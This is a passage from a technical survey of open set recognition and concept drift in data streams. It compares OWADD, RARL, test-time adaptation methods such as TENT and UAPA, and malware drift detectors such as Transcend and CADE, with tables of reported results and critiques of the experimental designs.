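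OWADD fits the density curve to errors from the first chunk, which the autoencoder also trained on. Networks usually reproduce their training samples better than new ones, so the curve may be centred on errors that are too small, and OWADD may then reject more samples from known classes.

Using a single number, the reconstruction error, saves memory, but bees and wasps can have the same error, so OWADD cannot sort rejected samples into classes. It also has no step for learning them under separate labels.

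### OWADD as a drift detector

Komorniczak compared OWADD's alarms with those of six other unsupervised detectors. Four of them (OCDD, PADD, CDDD and MD3) also appeared in her study of the OWDSG generator. MD3 normally needs some true labels, which she replaced with k-means clusters. The remaining two are D3, which trains a simple model to tell old data from new and raises an alarm if the model separates them easily, and KSDD, which applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the average of the features.

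Both the arrival of a new class and a drift in the known classes counted as events. Three measures describe the alarms, and lower is better for each: the average distance in chunks from an alarm to the nearest event, the average distance from an event to the nearest alarm, and a count error that compares the number of alarms with the number of events. The table gives results for streams with seven new classes. The first number in each cell is for the weakest separation between clusters (1.0) and the second is for the strongest (3.0).

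| Detector | Alarm to nearest event | Event to nearest alarm | Count error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWADD | 3.9 / 2.1 | 11.8 / 3.7 | 0.80 / 0.19 |
| D3 | 6.3 / 6.0 | 8.8 / 6.6 | 0.29 / 0.34 |
| KSDD | 6.1 / 4.8 | 9.1 / 9.0 | 0.29 / 0.33 |
| OCDD | 5.1 / 3.6 | 25.7 / 11.4 | 1.93 / 0.73 |
| PADD | 5.5 / 4.5 | 4.0 / 2.7 | 0.56 / 0.49 |
| CDDD | 2.6 / 1.5 | 17.6 / 14.5 | 2.56 / 1.77 |
| MD3 | 5.6 / 2.4 | 5.4 / 5.0 | 0.21 / 0.30 |

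These streams had between seven and eleven events in 200 chunks. If the events were evenly spread, an alarm at a random time would be about six chunks from the nearest one. So with weak separation, the alarms of D3, KSDD, PADD and MD3 were hardly closer to events than random alarms would be. PADD's distances from event to alarm were short, but any detector that raises alarms often enough will have one near each event.

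OWADD's alarms were better placed, but when separation was weak, many events had no alarm nearby. When separation was strong, it did well on all three measures. Across all types of stream, OWADD had the best average rank for the count error, though it was not significantly different from MD3. It ranked second for the distance from alarm to event and third for the distance from event to alarm.

Komorniczak tuned every method's settings on these kinds of stream beforehand, so the results show what each can do when the user already knows what to expect. The experiment's scoring also doesn't reward a method for distinguishing drift from a new class. OWADD raises the same alarm for both and retrains its adapting autoencoder either way.

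### OWADD as a novelty detector

The second experiment tested how well the fixed copy separates known samples from unknown ones. The streams began with two known classes and gained five, seven or nine new ones, with the newest making up 20% of each chunk. Komorniczak compared OWADD with ECSMiner, MINAS and two simple baselines, CND and OCND. CND rejects a sample if a neural network's highest class probability is below 0.9. OCND uses a one-class SVM to draw a boundary around known samples.

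Known samples are the positive class here, so recall is the share of known samples a method accepts, and specificity is the share of unknown samples it rejects. The table shows streams with five new classes, again with the weakest separation first.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWADD | 0.614 / 0.882 | 0.808 / 0.843 | 0.421 / 0.921 |
| ECSMiner | 0.601 / 0.841 | 0.731 / 0.686 | 0.473 / 0.996 |
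| MINAS | 0.513 / 0.885 | 0.970 / 0.970 | 0.058 / 0.802 |
| CND | 0.583 / 0.774 | 0.695 / 0.969 | 0.471 / 0.579 |
| OCND | 0.587 / 0.736 | 0.448 / 0.480 | 0.727 / 0.991 |

Class separation made more difference than the choice of method. ECSMiner's balanced accuracy rose from 0.601 with weakly separated classes to 0.841 with strongly separated ones. The whole gain came from rejecting more unknown samples, 47% in the first case and nearly all in the second, since its acceptance of known samples fell slightly. With weak separation, no method scored far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and MINAS accepted 94% of the unknown samples.

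OWADD had the best average rank for balanced accuracy over all the streams, but its lead over ECSMiner was not statistically significant. When separation was strongest, MINAS was marginally better with five new classes and clearly better with nine (0.926 against 0.899). OCND had low recall because Komorniczak set the SVM's parameter $\nu$ to 0.5, which allows up to half of the training samples to fall outside the boundary. OCND then rejected about half of the known samples in the test.

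OWADD is meant for streams with both drift and new classes, but the known classes in this experiment did not drift. Drift would be a hard test for the fixed copy, which does not adapt. Even without drift, OWADD rejected 16% of known samples in the strongly separated streams.

The rival methods also worked under conditions they were not designed for. Komorniczak trained them on the labelled first chunk and did not update them again, to compare all methods without labels during the stream. ECSMiner needs labels for its updates, but MINAS does not, so MINAS could have continued to learn without them. MINAS also had only 200 samples from which to learn the known classes, whereas de Faria and colleagues gave it 10% of each dataset, or at least 10,000 samples.

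## What happens to rejection when a neural network's features change as it learns?

ECSMiner and MINAS compare samples by their raw features, so a sample's features stay the same while the method learns. A deep neural network computes its own features in its hidden layers, and each training update can change them. Distances, rejection thresholds and class prototypes (the typical features of each class) calculated before an update may no longer fit the features the network computes after it.

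Suppose the insect trap measures each insect's wing-beat frequency $x_1$ and signal strength $x_2$, both rescaled, and a small network combines them into one feature, $z = ax_1 + bx_2$. A typical mosquito has the measurements (0, 1) and a typical bee (2, 1). With $a = b = 1$, the mosquito's feature is 1 and the bee's is 3. The system stores 1 as the mosquito prototype and accepts a sample as a mosquito if its feature is less than 1 away from the prototype.

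| Weights $(a, b)$ | Mosquito's feature | Bee's feature | Decision with the stored prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | Accepts the mosquito, rejects the bee |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | Rejects the mosquito, accepts the bee |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | Accepts both |

With the weights (1, −1), the prototype is out of date, but recomputing it from a few stored mosquitoes would move it to −1 and correct both decisions. With the weights (0, 1), no prototype or threshold can separate the two insects, because the network gives them the same feature value. Training can produce such weights if frequency doesn't help tell the known classes apart, since nothing in the training objective then preserves it.

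Neither insect changed in this example, so there was no concept drift. The system needs old mosquito samples to update its prototype after the network changes, but those samples can be misleading if the mosquitoes themselves have changed. Freezing the network, as OWADD does with one of its autoencoders, keeps its features fixed but also stops it from learning features that would separate new classes.

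### Forgetting and feature distortion

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of performance on earlier classes when a network trains on new ones. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) reports an extreme example in a network that identifies drones by their radio signals. When the network learned new drone types without stored samples of the old ones, its accuracy on the old types fell to 0%. Replay, which mixes stored samples into the new training data, restored accuracy on the old types to 100% with a budget setting of only five. Accuracy on the new types was about 98%.

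Good accuracy doesn't guarantee that the features still suit rejection, though. In an early study of this problem, Xu, Grohnfeldt and Kao (2023), in *OpenIncrement*, measured how well the classes stay apart:

$$R_s = \frac{S_{\text{intra}}}{S_{\text{inter}}}.$$

$S_{\text{intra}}$ is the average squared distance from a sample to the centre of its class, and $S_{\text{inter}}$ is the squared distance between the two closest class centres. Methods that reject by distance work better when the ratio $S_{\text{intra}}/S_{\text{inter}}$ is low.

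Xu and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and added ten classes at a time. A network trained on all 100 classes together had a ratio of 3.8, while four established incremental methods had ratios from 7.2 to 12.3. One of them, iCaRL, uses replay, so replay did not prevent the distortion. The ratio compares squared distances, so after joint training a typical sample was about twice as far from its class centre as the two closest centres were from each other. After incremental training, it was up to 3.5 times as far.

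They attributed the distortion to training that preserves a network's outputs but not the distances and angles between samples. Their method preserves these distances and angles for stored samples and adds a contrastive loss, which pulls samples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. With 2,000 stored images, its AUROC for ten unknown classes was 0.72. Without the contrastive loss, the AUROC was 0.60, about the same as for a version that preserved only the outputs (0.61). The contrastive loss therefore seems to have mattered more than preserving the distances and angles.

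AUROC also fell with accuracy over the sessions. Forgetting is probably not the only reason, because more known classes are harder to keep apart. Even with joint training, $R_s$ rose from 2.5 with ten classes to 3.8 with 100.

### Prototypes that stay in place

In *Evolving from Unknown to Known*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) define incremental open set recognition as a task in which a network learns classes in stages and, at each stage, must classify inputs from the classes it has learned and reject the rest. Their method, retentive angular representation learning (RARL), fixes the position of every prototype before training starts.

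The prototypes form an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair of vectors is separated by the same angle, which is as large as possible. For $K$ prototypes, the cosine of the angle is $-1/(K-1)$. Three prototypes in a plane are 120° apart, and 100 prototypes in a space with enough dimensions are just over 90° apart. RARL sets up one prototype for each dimension of the feature space. When a new class arrives, RARL assigns it an unused prototype and leaves the others where they are.

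Even when the prototypes are fixed, an update can move the features of old classes away from them. RARL therefore stores 20 images per class for replay. It also penalises the network if an image's features point in a different direction than they did before the current stage.

Unused prototypes are called inactive. Earlier methods with fixed prototypes included the inactive ones in the softmax, which pushes known samples away from them. Yang and colleagues argue that unknown samples then tend to fall into the narrow gaps between known classes. RARL leaves the inactive prototypes out:

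$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(\eta \cos(m_c, z))}{\sum_{k \in \text{known}} \exp(\eta \cos(m_k, z))},$$

where $z$ is the feature vector of $x$, $m_c$ is the prototype of class $c$, and $\eta$ is a learned scale. No unknown samples take part in the training, so nothing steers them towards the inactive prototypes directly. The idea is that they will fall there because the space is free.

The evidence for this part of the design is weak. Yang and colleagues state that including all the prototypes gave the worst result in the first stage, but in their table that version has a higher OSCR (68.7%) than the basic version, which left out the inactive prototypes (67.8%). In later stages the two versions also differ in the penalty on moving features, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the prototypes.

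RARL also creates virtual classes to widen the margins between known ones. It mixes images from a training batch with $K_b$ classes:

$$x_i^V = 0.5\,x_i + \frac{0.5}{K_b - 1}\sum_{j \neq i} x_j.$$

With six classes, a virtual image mixes 50% of one image with 10% of each of five others. Each virtual class has its own learnable prototype, and the network learns to keep real samples away from the virtual class that resembles them. This should leave an empty margin around each known class.

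Two corrections deal with imbalance. During training on virtual classes, one prototype attracts each sample and many repel it. RARL replaces the cosine similarity $\cos\theta$ with $(\cos\theta - a)/(1-a)$, where $a$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With $a = 0.2$, a similarity of 0.8 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.2 becomes 0. The lower values strengthen the pull towards the right prototype and weaken the push from the others.

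RARL's second correction addresses the imbalance between old and new classes. In CIFAR-100, a new class has 500 training images, while an old one has only 20 stored images. *OpenCIL* (2024), a benchmark that paired four incremental models with 15 detection methods, found that incremental models can be severely biased towards new classes. RARL lowers the computed similarity of old samples to their prototypes, which increases the old samples' loss and therefore their influence on the update.

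On its own, this second correction raised the average OSCR on CIFAR-100 from 45.1% to 47.5%, while the virtual classes with their own correction raised it to 46.1%. Using all of them together raised it to 49.1%. Reducing forgetting therefore contributed more than widening the margins.

### How well RARL rejects

Yang and colleagues tested RARL starting with 20 classes on CIFAR-100 and with 50 or 60 of the 200 classes on TinyImageNet. At each stage, the unknown classes were those the network would learn next. If the stages added equal numbers of classes, as the class counts suggest, the eight-stage CIFAR-100 test began with 20 known and ten unknown classes and ended with 90 known and ten unknown, so β fell from 0.33 to 0.10.

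The table shows accuracy on known classes, AUROC and OSCR, each averaged over the stages. LUCIR is an incremental learning method that also uses replay and cosine similarity. The softmax baseline uses ordinary training with replay.

| Dataset and stages | Softmax | LUCIR | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 47.3% / 0.61 / 0.36 | 57.2% / 0.64 / 0.45 | 62.6% / 0.67 / 0.49 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 | 57.0% / 0.66 / 0.45 | 66.6% / 0.69 / 0.53 | 70.6% / 0.69 / 0.55 |
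| TinyImageNet, 10 | 33.3% / 0.59 / 0.26 | 47.6% / 0.65 / 0.39 | 52.9% / 0.65 / 0.43 |
| TinyImageNet, 7 | 35.9% / 0.60 / 0.28 | 51.0% / 0.66 / 0.42 | 55.5% / 0.67 / 0.45 |

RARL's average accuracy was four to five percentage points higher than LUCIR's, but its AUROC was only 0.003 to 0.027 higher. Most of the improvement in OSCR is therefore probably due to better labelling of known classes. In the last stage of the eight-stage test, RARL's AUROC was only 0.62.

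Open set recognition methods designed for fixed datasets mostly did worse than methods designed for incremental learning. Yang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because a network that can no longer tell its known classes apart is also poor at recognising inputs from unknown classes.

Each stage's unknown classes got correct labels in the next stage, whether or not the network had rejected them. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also adds classes in stages, but tests rejection on all the classes not yet added. On CIFAR-100, its tests range from 40 known and 60 unknown classes to 90 known and 10 unknown. It reports good separation between known and unknown samples without storing old ones, so replay may not be essential for rejection.

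### Confidence without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a trained network on unlabelled samples while it is in use. TENT, a widely used method by Wang and colleagues, adjusts only the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. It recalculates their statistics from the current batch and trains their parameters to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

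An update that lowers the entropy of a network's predictions makes the network more confident. This may help when fog has made it unsure about a car, but if the object belongs to an unknown class, the network becomes more confident in a wrong label.

Take a network with three known classes that gives an unknown sample the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a known sample (0.9, 0.06, 0.04). Gradient descent on entropy changes each logit by

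$$z_k \leftarrow z_k + \eta\, p_k(\ln p_k + H),$$

where $\eta$ is now the learning rate. The table shows the result with $\eta = 1$ and updates applied directly to each sample's logits. A real network would change parameters that all samples share.

| Updates | Unknown sample's probabilities | Its entropy | Known sample's entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
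| 1 | 0.56, 0.27, 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.73, 0.17, 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.88, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

If the system rejects samples whose largest probability is below 0.7, it rejects the unknown sample at first but accepts it after three updates. A higher threshold would help only for a while, because the difference between the two samples also shrinks. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) found that a larger entropy difference between known and unknown samples is associated with better rejection, and that TENT reduces this difference. Here the adaptation itself produces the confidence, although a softmax classifier can also be overconfident far from its training data without any adaptation.

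*Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to the length of the feature vectors. A class's logit is the product of the length of its weight vector, the length of the feature vector and the cosine of the angle between them. The class weights stay fixed during adaptation, so lengthening the feature vectors is an easy way to increase confidence. Doubling the length turns logits of (1, 0.5, 0) into (2, 1, 0) and raises the largest probability from 0.51 to 0.67, without changing the vector's direction. In the paper's experiments, entropy minimisation lengthened the feature vectors of all inputs, whereas the lengths remained stable without adaptation.

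### Sorting the batch before learning from it

Open-set test-time adaptation tries to avoid this damage by first separating each batch into samples that look known and samples that look unknown. UniEnt, for example, minimises entropy for the first group and maximises it for the second. The system must therefore recognise unknown samples before it has adapted to the new conditions.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often common sorting rules are right on images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. The best possible entropy threshold, which they could find only by using the true answers, sorted 76% of samples correctly on CIFAR-10-C and 60% on Tiny-ImageNet-C. The rest would receive the wrong update.

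*Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) compared a fixed network with an adapting one for separating known from unknown samples. The stream applied 15 corruptions to CIFAR-100 images, changing the corruption every 100 batches. The fixed network marked more than half of the known samples as unknown because it had not adapted to the corruptions. The adapting network separated the samples well for the first 300 batches, but then its errors accumulated. When it wrongly marked a known sample as unknown, the update reduced its confidence in similar samples and made the same mistake more likely.

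An average of the adapting network's weights over time was more stable but adjusted slowly to each new corruption. Lee and colleagues therefore maximise entropy only if both the adapting network and the averaged one classify a sample as unknown. For predictions, they also combine these two with the original network, which has never learned from an unknown sample. With corrupted pictures of textures as the unknown samples, this gave an accuracy of 63% and an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 57% and 0.75 for UniEnt+, a variant of UniEnt.

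### UAPA, step by step

*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents UAPA, a method that combines a fixed and an adapting network in a different way.

1. It copies the trained network. The learned weights of the reference copy stay fixed, while the online copy adapts.
2. For each batch, the online copy makes its predictions before any update.
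3. The reference copy computes each sample's features $g_{\text{ref}}(x)$. UAPA compares their direction with the final-layer weights $w_c$ of each class, which serve as prototypes: $S_{\text{proto}} = 1 - \max_c \cos(g_{\text{ref}}(x), w_c)$.
4. UAPA computes an uncertainty from the online copy's logits $h_c$. With $C$ classes, it is $U = C/\sum_c(\ln(1+e^{h_c}) + 1)$, apart from a tiny constant. It then rescales $U$ so that the lowest value in the batch becomes 0 and the highest about 1, and calls the result $S_{\text{EU}}$.
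5. It combines the scores as $S = \lambda S_{\text{proto}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{EU}}$ and treats a sample as unknown if $S$ is at least $\tau$.
6. It updates the online copy's normalisation layers to lower the entropy of the samples it treats as known and raise that of the others. The update also pulls the features of the first group towards a prototype of their predicted class and pushes the second group away from the nearest prototype.
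7. The prototypes in step 6 are separate from the fixed weights in step 3. After every ten batches that contain samples it treats as known, UAPA moves each of these prototypes a tenth of the way towards the recent average for its class and rescales it to length 1.

*Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for using final-layer weights as prototypes. In a well-trained network, the features of each class tend to cluster tightly in the direction of that class's weights, a pattern called neural collapse. Lin and colleagues also point out that these prototypes can stop matching the features once the inputs shift, so their method updates the prototypes it uses for sorting.

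The rescaling in step 4 gives the least certain sample in every batch a score of about 1, even if the whole batch is known. For example, with three classes, logits of (5, 0, 0) give $U = 0.32$ and logits of (1, 0.5, 0) give $U = 0.50$. If these are the extremes of a batch, their rescaled scores are 0 and about 1. Only the prototype score can distinguish a batch of known samples from a batch of unknown ones. Lin and colleagues' threshold has a similar weakness, because it splits each batch into the two most compact groups and so labels one group unknown even when every sample is known.

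### What UAPA achieves

Hu and colleagues applied a series of corruptions to the images at the highest severity, without resetting the network between corruptions. Half of each batch came from unknown classes and had the same corruptions. The table gives AUROC and accuracy on known classes. In the last row, all classes come from the CIFAR collections, with 80% known and 20% unknown.

| Known and unknown images | No adaptation | TENT | UniEnt | UAPA |
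|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, house numbers | 81.7% / 0.78 | 79.1% / 0.68 | 84.3% / 0.92 | 84.5% / 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100-C, house numbers | 53.3% / 0.61 | 50.2% / 0.59 | 59.0% / 0.88 | 60.1% / 0.93 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C, other ImageNet images | 22.4% / 0.48 | 25.5% / 0.52 | 34.5% / 0.62 | 33.9% / 0.67 |
| Classes of the same collection | 66.8% / 0.47 | 73.7% / 0.61 | 73.7% / 0.62 | 74.5% / 0.64 |

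Comparing TENT with a method that only recalculates the normalisation statistics isolates the effect of entropy minimisation. On CIFAR-10-C, the simpler method had an accuracy of 84.2% and an AUROC of 0.80, so adding entropy minimisation lowered accuracy by five percentage points and AUROC by 0.13. When the unknown classes came from the same collection, the simpler method's AUROC was 0.62, almost the same as TENT's. Entropy minimisation did little harm there, but the simpler method already separated known and unknown classes poorly.

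UAPA scored highest at distinguishing house numbers from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, which is easy because they look very different. When the unknown classes came from the same collection as the known ones, as is usual in open set recognition, the AUROC fell to 0.64 and the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate was 88%. If known samples count as positives, as is usual, a threshold that accepts 95% of them would also accept 88% of the unknown ones.

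The comparisons between methods also depend heavily on the settings. Zhao and colleagues' method, ROSETTA, shortens the feature vectors of samples that look unknown instead of maximising their entropy. ROSETTA added to TENT had an AUROC of 0.94 on CIFAR-10-C in their paper, but only 0.85 when Hu and colleagues ran it. TENT's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C with house numbers was 55% in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, 50% in Hu and colleagues', and 21% in Lee and colleagues', although the network scored 53% before adaptation in all three. Hu and colleagues used a single random seed and changed $\lambda$ and $\tau$ between networks, setting $\tau$ to 0.65 for one and 0.9 for another.

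The share of unknown samples mattered less. On CIFAR-10-C, UAPA had the highest OSCR at every share from 10% to 90%, and its score fell only at 90%. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of unknown classes from two to ten, using house-number digits, and ROSETTA's OSCR stayed between 81% and 82%. Neither method learns "unknown" from labels, so neither gets the extra examples that helped the incremental classifier of Barcina-Blanco and colleagues as β rose.

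Methods that maximise entropy have more trouble with batches that contain no unknown samples. In a test with only known classes, adding UniEnt to TENT lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 85.9% to 83.3%. ROSETTA reached 84.0%, also below TENT alone. In a garden where a new insect appears only occasionally, this loss of accuracy would recur in most batches.

### Growing class lists and drifting streams

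Yang, Xu and their colleagues add classes in stages, but their known classes do not drift. Lee, Zhao, Hu and their colleagues change the inputs of the known classes, but their networks never learn a new class. None of these experiments combines drift with learning new classes, and a garden trap's classifier would have to handle both.

In any stream, an update can make a stored prototype outdated, whether the samples arrive in stages or one by one, and entropy minimisation raises confidence on unknown samples regardless of their order. Lee and colleagues also observed that sorting errors accumulate in a changing sequence, which is the closest of these results to a drifting stream.

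Replay is less certain to work in drifting streams. RARL's 20 stored images per class remain typical because the classes never change, but in summer, replaying 20 mosquito recordings from spring could pull the network back towards spring conditions. RARL also makes 160 training passes over the data at each stage, with all the labels available, whereas many stream methods process each sample once and receive its label later.

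Entropy minimisation cannot adapt a network to real drift either. In the earlier example of two species that swap wing-beat frequencies, the network would still predict the outdated labels with high confidence. Entropy would already be low, so minimising it would not correct the labels.

The corruptions are mostly artificial too, though Zhao and colleagues also tested ROSETTA on real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. There it beat TENT by at most 0.25 percentage points at labelling known objects, and the reported scores don't measure rejection.

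In Lee and colleagues' stream of 1,500 batches, sorting with the adapting network alone began to fail after about 300. A method that works for all 1,500 could still fail later in a stream with no planned end.

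## What do malware and network traffic streams show?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose when known classes would drift and when new ones would arrive. Nobody sets such a schedule for malware (malicious software) or network traffic, and some of the change comes from attackers trying to avoid detection.

Analysts group malware into families whose members share code or behaviour, and a classifier can treat each family as a class. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, contains 1,380 malware families, but only ten appear in every year before 2025. Families that survive also change. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) points out that malware authors have a profit motive to disguise their programs. *HYDRA* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites a research system whose F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within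 six months of deployment. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) notes that on a network, both normal traffic and attacks change.

Security researchers often use "concept drift" for both the appearance of a new class and a change within a known class. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls the first type A drift and the second type B.

### One family, from first sample to label

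Tinba, a trojan that targets banking websites, was one of the unknown families in a test of CADE, a detector for unfamiliar samples. The Tinba samples were closest to Wabot, one of the known families. The table shows what happens to an unknown family like Tinba in a hypothetical stream, assuming that the closed-set classifier assigns it to the closest known family.

| Stage | Closed-set classifier | Classifier that can reject |
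|---|---|---|
| The first Tinba sample arrives | "Wabot", possibly with high confidence | "Unknown", if the sample is far enough from Wabot |
| Another 200 arrive | 200 more "Wabot" samples, which look like a surge in an old family | 200 more rejections, if they are also far enough away |
| An analyst identifies one as Tinba | Still "Wabot" | Still "unknown" |
| Both models retrain on labelled Tinba samples | "Tinba" | "Tinba" |
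| The next new family arrives | One of the known families, which now include Tinba | "Unknown", if it is far enough from all of them |

A detector that only separates malicious programs from benign ones can correctly label Tinba malicious without having been trained on that family. If it labels Tinba benign, however, the trojan gets through. The security company Blue Hexagon suggested Tinba for the test because the family had often evaded detectors based on machine learning.

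The analyst's label can take a long time to arrive. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,172 Android malware samples that experts had described in public reports. Only 29% of the samples appeared in a report within 90 days of their first submission to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. For 28%, the report came more than a year after submission. These figures measure when the labels became public, and security companies may have known some of them sooner.

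Automatic labels are faster to produce than expert labels but less reliable. Two tools that derive family names from antivirus results agreed with each other but contradicted the experts on 25% of the samples that both had labelled. When Bai and colleagues scored classifiers against the expert labels, those trained on antivirus labels were about 60% accurate, while those trained on expert labels were over 96% accurate. Mislabelling can also hide a new family if its samples are given the name of an old one.

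### Why random splits flatter a model

A random split puts samples from every period into both training and test data. The model can then learn from later variants of a family before it is tested on earlier ones.

Random splits also remove most of the unknown classes. Suppose a family has five samples and 20% of all samples go into the test set. The chance that all five land there, leaving the family unknown, is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. Even a family with two samples would be unknown just 4% of the time. *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences* (2025) split its data by time instead, and two families, Adload and Lokibot, belonged to the later period. The paper kept both out of training to serve as new families in the test.

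TESSERACT, a framework that Barbero and colleagues use, requires tests to follow time order and include a realistic share of malware. It summarises results with the area under time (AUT), which is roughly a score's average over the test months.

Sorting the samples by date can still leak future information through the labels. A researcher who trains on everything before January usually has labels that experts assigned later, some perhaps a year later, which a system working in January would not have had. A strict test would also have to order the labels by the date they were assigned.

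### From the Extreme Value Machine to Transcend

*Incremental Open Set Intrusion Recognition Using Extreme Value Machine* (2017), an early attempt to bring open set recognition to intrusion detection, applied the Extreme Value Machine to the KDD Cup 99 network data. This classifier fits a bounded region around each class and can add classes without full retraining. It performed about as well as the Weibull-SVM, an earlier open set classifier. This is evidence that the method can work on network records. But the data were already 18 years old, so the result doesn't show whether it could handle current traffic.

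Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues introduced in the same year, checks each prediction of an existing classifier. It measures how strange a sample looks compared with earlier samples of the predicted class. The sample's p-value is the fraction of those earlier samples that look at least as strange. If the classifier labels an app "benign" and only 20 of 1,000 earlier benign apps look at least as strange, the app's p-value is 0.02. Transcend rejects the prediction if the p-value is below a threshold for that class.

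The result depends on the definition of "strange". Barbero and colleagues describe a measure for SVMs that treats a sample as stranger the closer it lies to the decision boundary. A new malware family far from the boundary on the benign side would then look like a typical benign app and pass the check, as class C did with the softmax threshold.

The original test combined two Android datasets, Drebin and the slightly newer Marvin, to simulate drift. Barbero and colleagues found that the malware in the two datasets differed far more than malware normally changes over time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions, was 697, compared with an average of 190 in their own time-ordered data. The large difference probably made the drifted samples easier to spot.

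They gave their improved version, Transcendent, a harder test, using 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from January 2014 to December 2018. They trained a linear SVM and set the thresholds on apps from 2014, then tested the system on each month of the next four years without updating it. They chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of all apps.

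The table gives the AUT of the F1 score for two versions. The first sets aside part of the training data to calibrate the p-values, and the second repeats this over ten parts and takes a vote. The last two rows use the classifier's own probabilities instead of p-values.

| Method | All apps, no rejection | Accepted apps | Rejected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single calibration set, p-values | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
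| Ten parts, p-values | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| Single calibration set, probabilities | 0.405 | 0.388 | 0.426 |
| Ten parts, probabilities | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

Rejecting apps by p-value clearly helped, but rejecting them by probability hardly did. With a single calibration set, F1 on the accepted apps stayed above 0.8 for two years.

The F1 score of 0.000 for rejected apps means that the classifier would have mislabelled all the malware among them. Barbero and colleagues take it to mean that the classifier would have mislabelled every rejected app, but F1 doesn't count benign apps that the classifier labels correctly, so the system could have rejected thousands of those and still scored zero. The experiment also had only two classes, "malicious" and "benign", so it measures how well the system catches likely mistakes, whether they come from a new malware family or a changed one, not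 how well it recognises new families.

### CADE

Yang, Guo and colleagues designed CADE mainly to detect new families. It trains an autoencoder with an extra contrastive loss term. For two samples at distance $d$ in the compressed space, the penalty is $d^2$ if they belong to the same family and $\max(0, m-d)^2$ if they do not, so training pushes samples from different families apart until they are $m$ apart.

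For a new sample, CADE measures the distance $d_i$ to the centroid of each family $i$ and computes

$$A_i = \frac{|d_i - \tilde d_i|}{\text{MAD}_i}.$$

Here $\tilde d_i$ is the median distance of the family's training samples from their centroid, and $\text{MAD}_i$ is the median deviation from $\tilde d_i$, multiplied by a constant. CADE rejects the sample if $A_i$ is above 3.5 for every family. For a family with a median distance of 2, CADE accepts distances up to 3.75 if the MAD is 0.5, and up to 9 if the MAD is 2. The limit therefore depends on each family's spread, unlike sOSR's single entropy threshold. Because $A_i$ uses an absolute value, CADE also rejects samples within 0.25 of the centroid when the MAD is 0.5, although few samples are likely to lie there.

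One test used eight malware families from Drebin, treating each in turn as the unknown family. CADE's precision, recall and F1 all averaged 0.96, compared with an F1 of 0.80 for Transcend. The known families were split 80:20 into training and test data in time order, but the unknown family went into the test data regardless of its age.

The larger test used 20,613 Windows malware samples from Blue Hexagon. Training data ran from 29 August 2019 to 10 January 2020, and test data covered the following month. The researchers trained on the 5, 10 or 15 largest families and left out the rest. CADE received no labels during the test month. The β values are based on the assumption that every known family occurs in the test.

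| Known families | Unknown families | β | Precision | Recall | Unknown families detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 165 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 161 |
| 10 | 160 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 153 |
| 15 | 155 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 140 |

These are good results on real malware with many unknown families. However, the researchers removed all but the largest families from the training data, so some of the families unknown to the model may have already been circulating for months.

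As the number of known families grew, more test samples from those families lay farther from the training data than samples of unknown families did. These changed variants caused most of the false alarms. The same thing happened on Drebin when FakeInstaller was the unknown family. The time split left few early samples of two known families, GingerMaster and Plankton, and CADE rejected many of their later variants. So in real data, a detector can mistake drift in a known class for novelty, even when it uses a learned distance.

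Yang, Guo and colleagues also tested CADE on drift within the two classes "malicious" and "benign". A classifier trained on Drebin had an F1 of 0.70 on Marvin. Retraining it with analysts' labels for 150 samples selected by CADE raised the F1 to 0.92, compared with 0.74 when Transcend selected the 150 samples. But these are the same two datasets that Barbero and colleagues criticised, and Yang, Guo and colleagues split Marvin at random into samples available for labelling and samples for testing.

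A later critique, *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024), objects that CADE's autoencoder is separate from the classifier it monitors, so the autoencoder can miss a change that matters only to the classifier.

### Drift and new families in the same test

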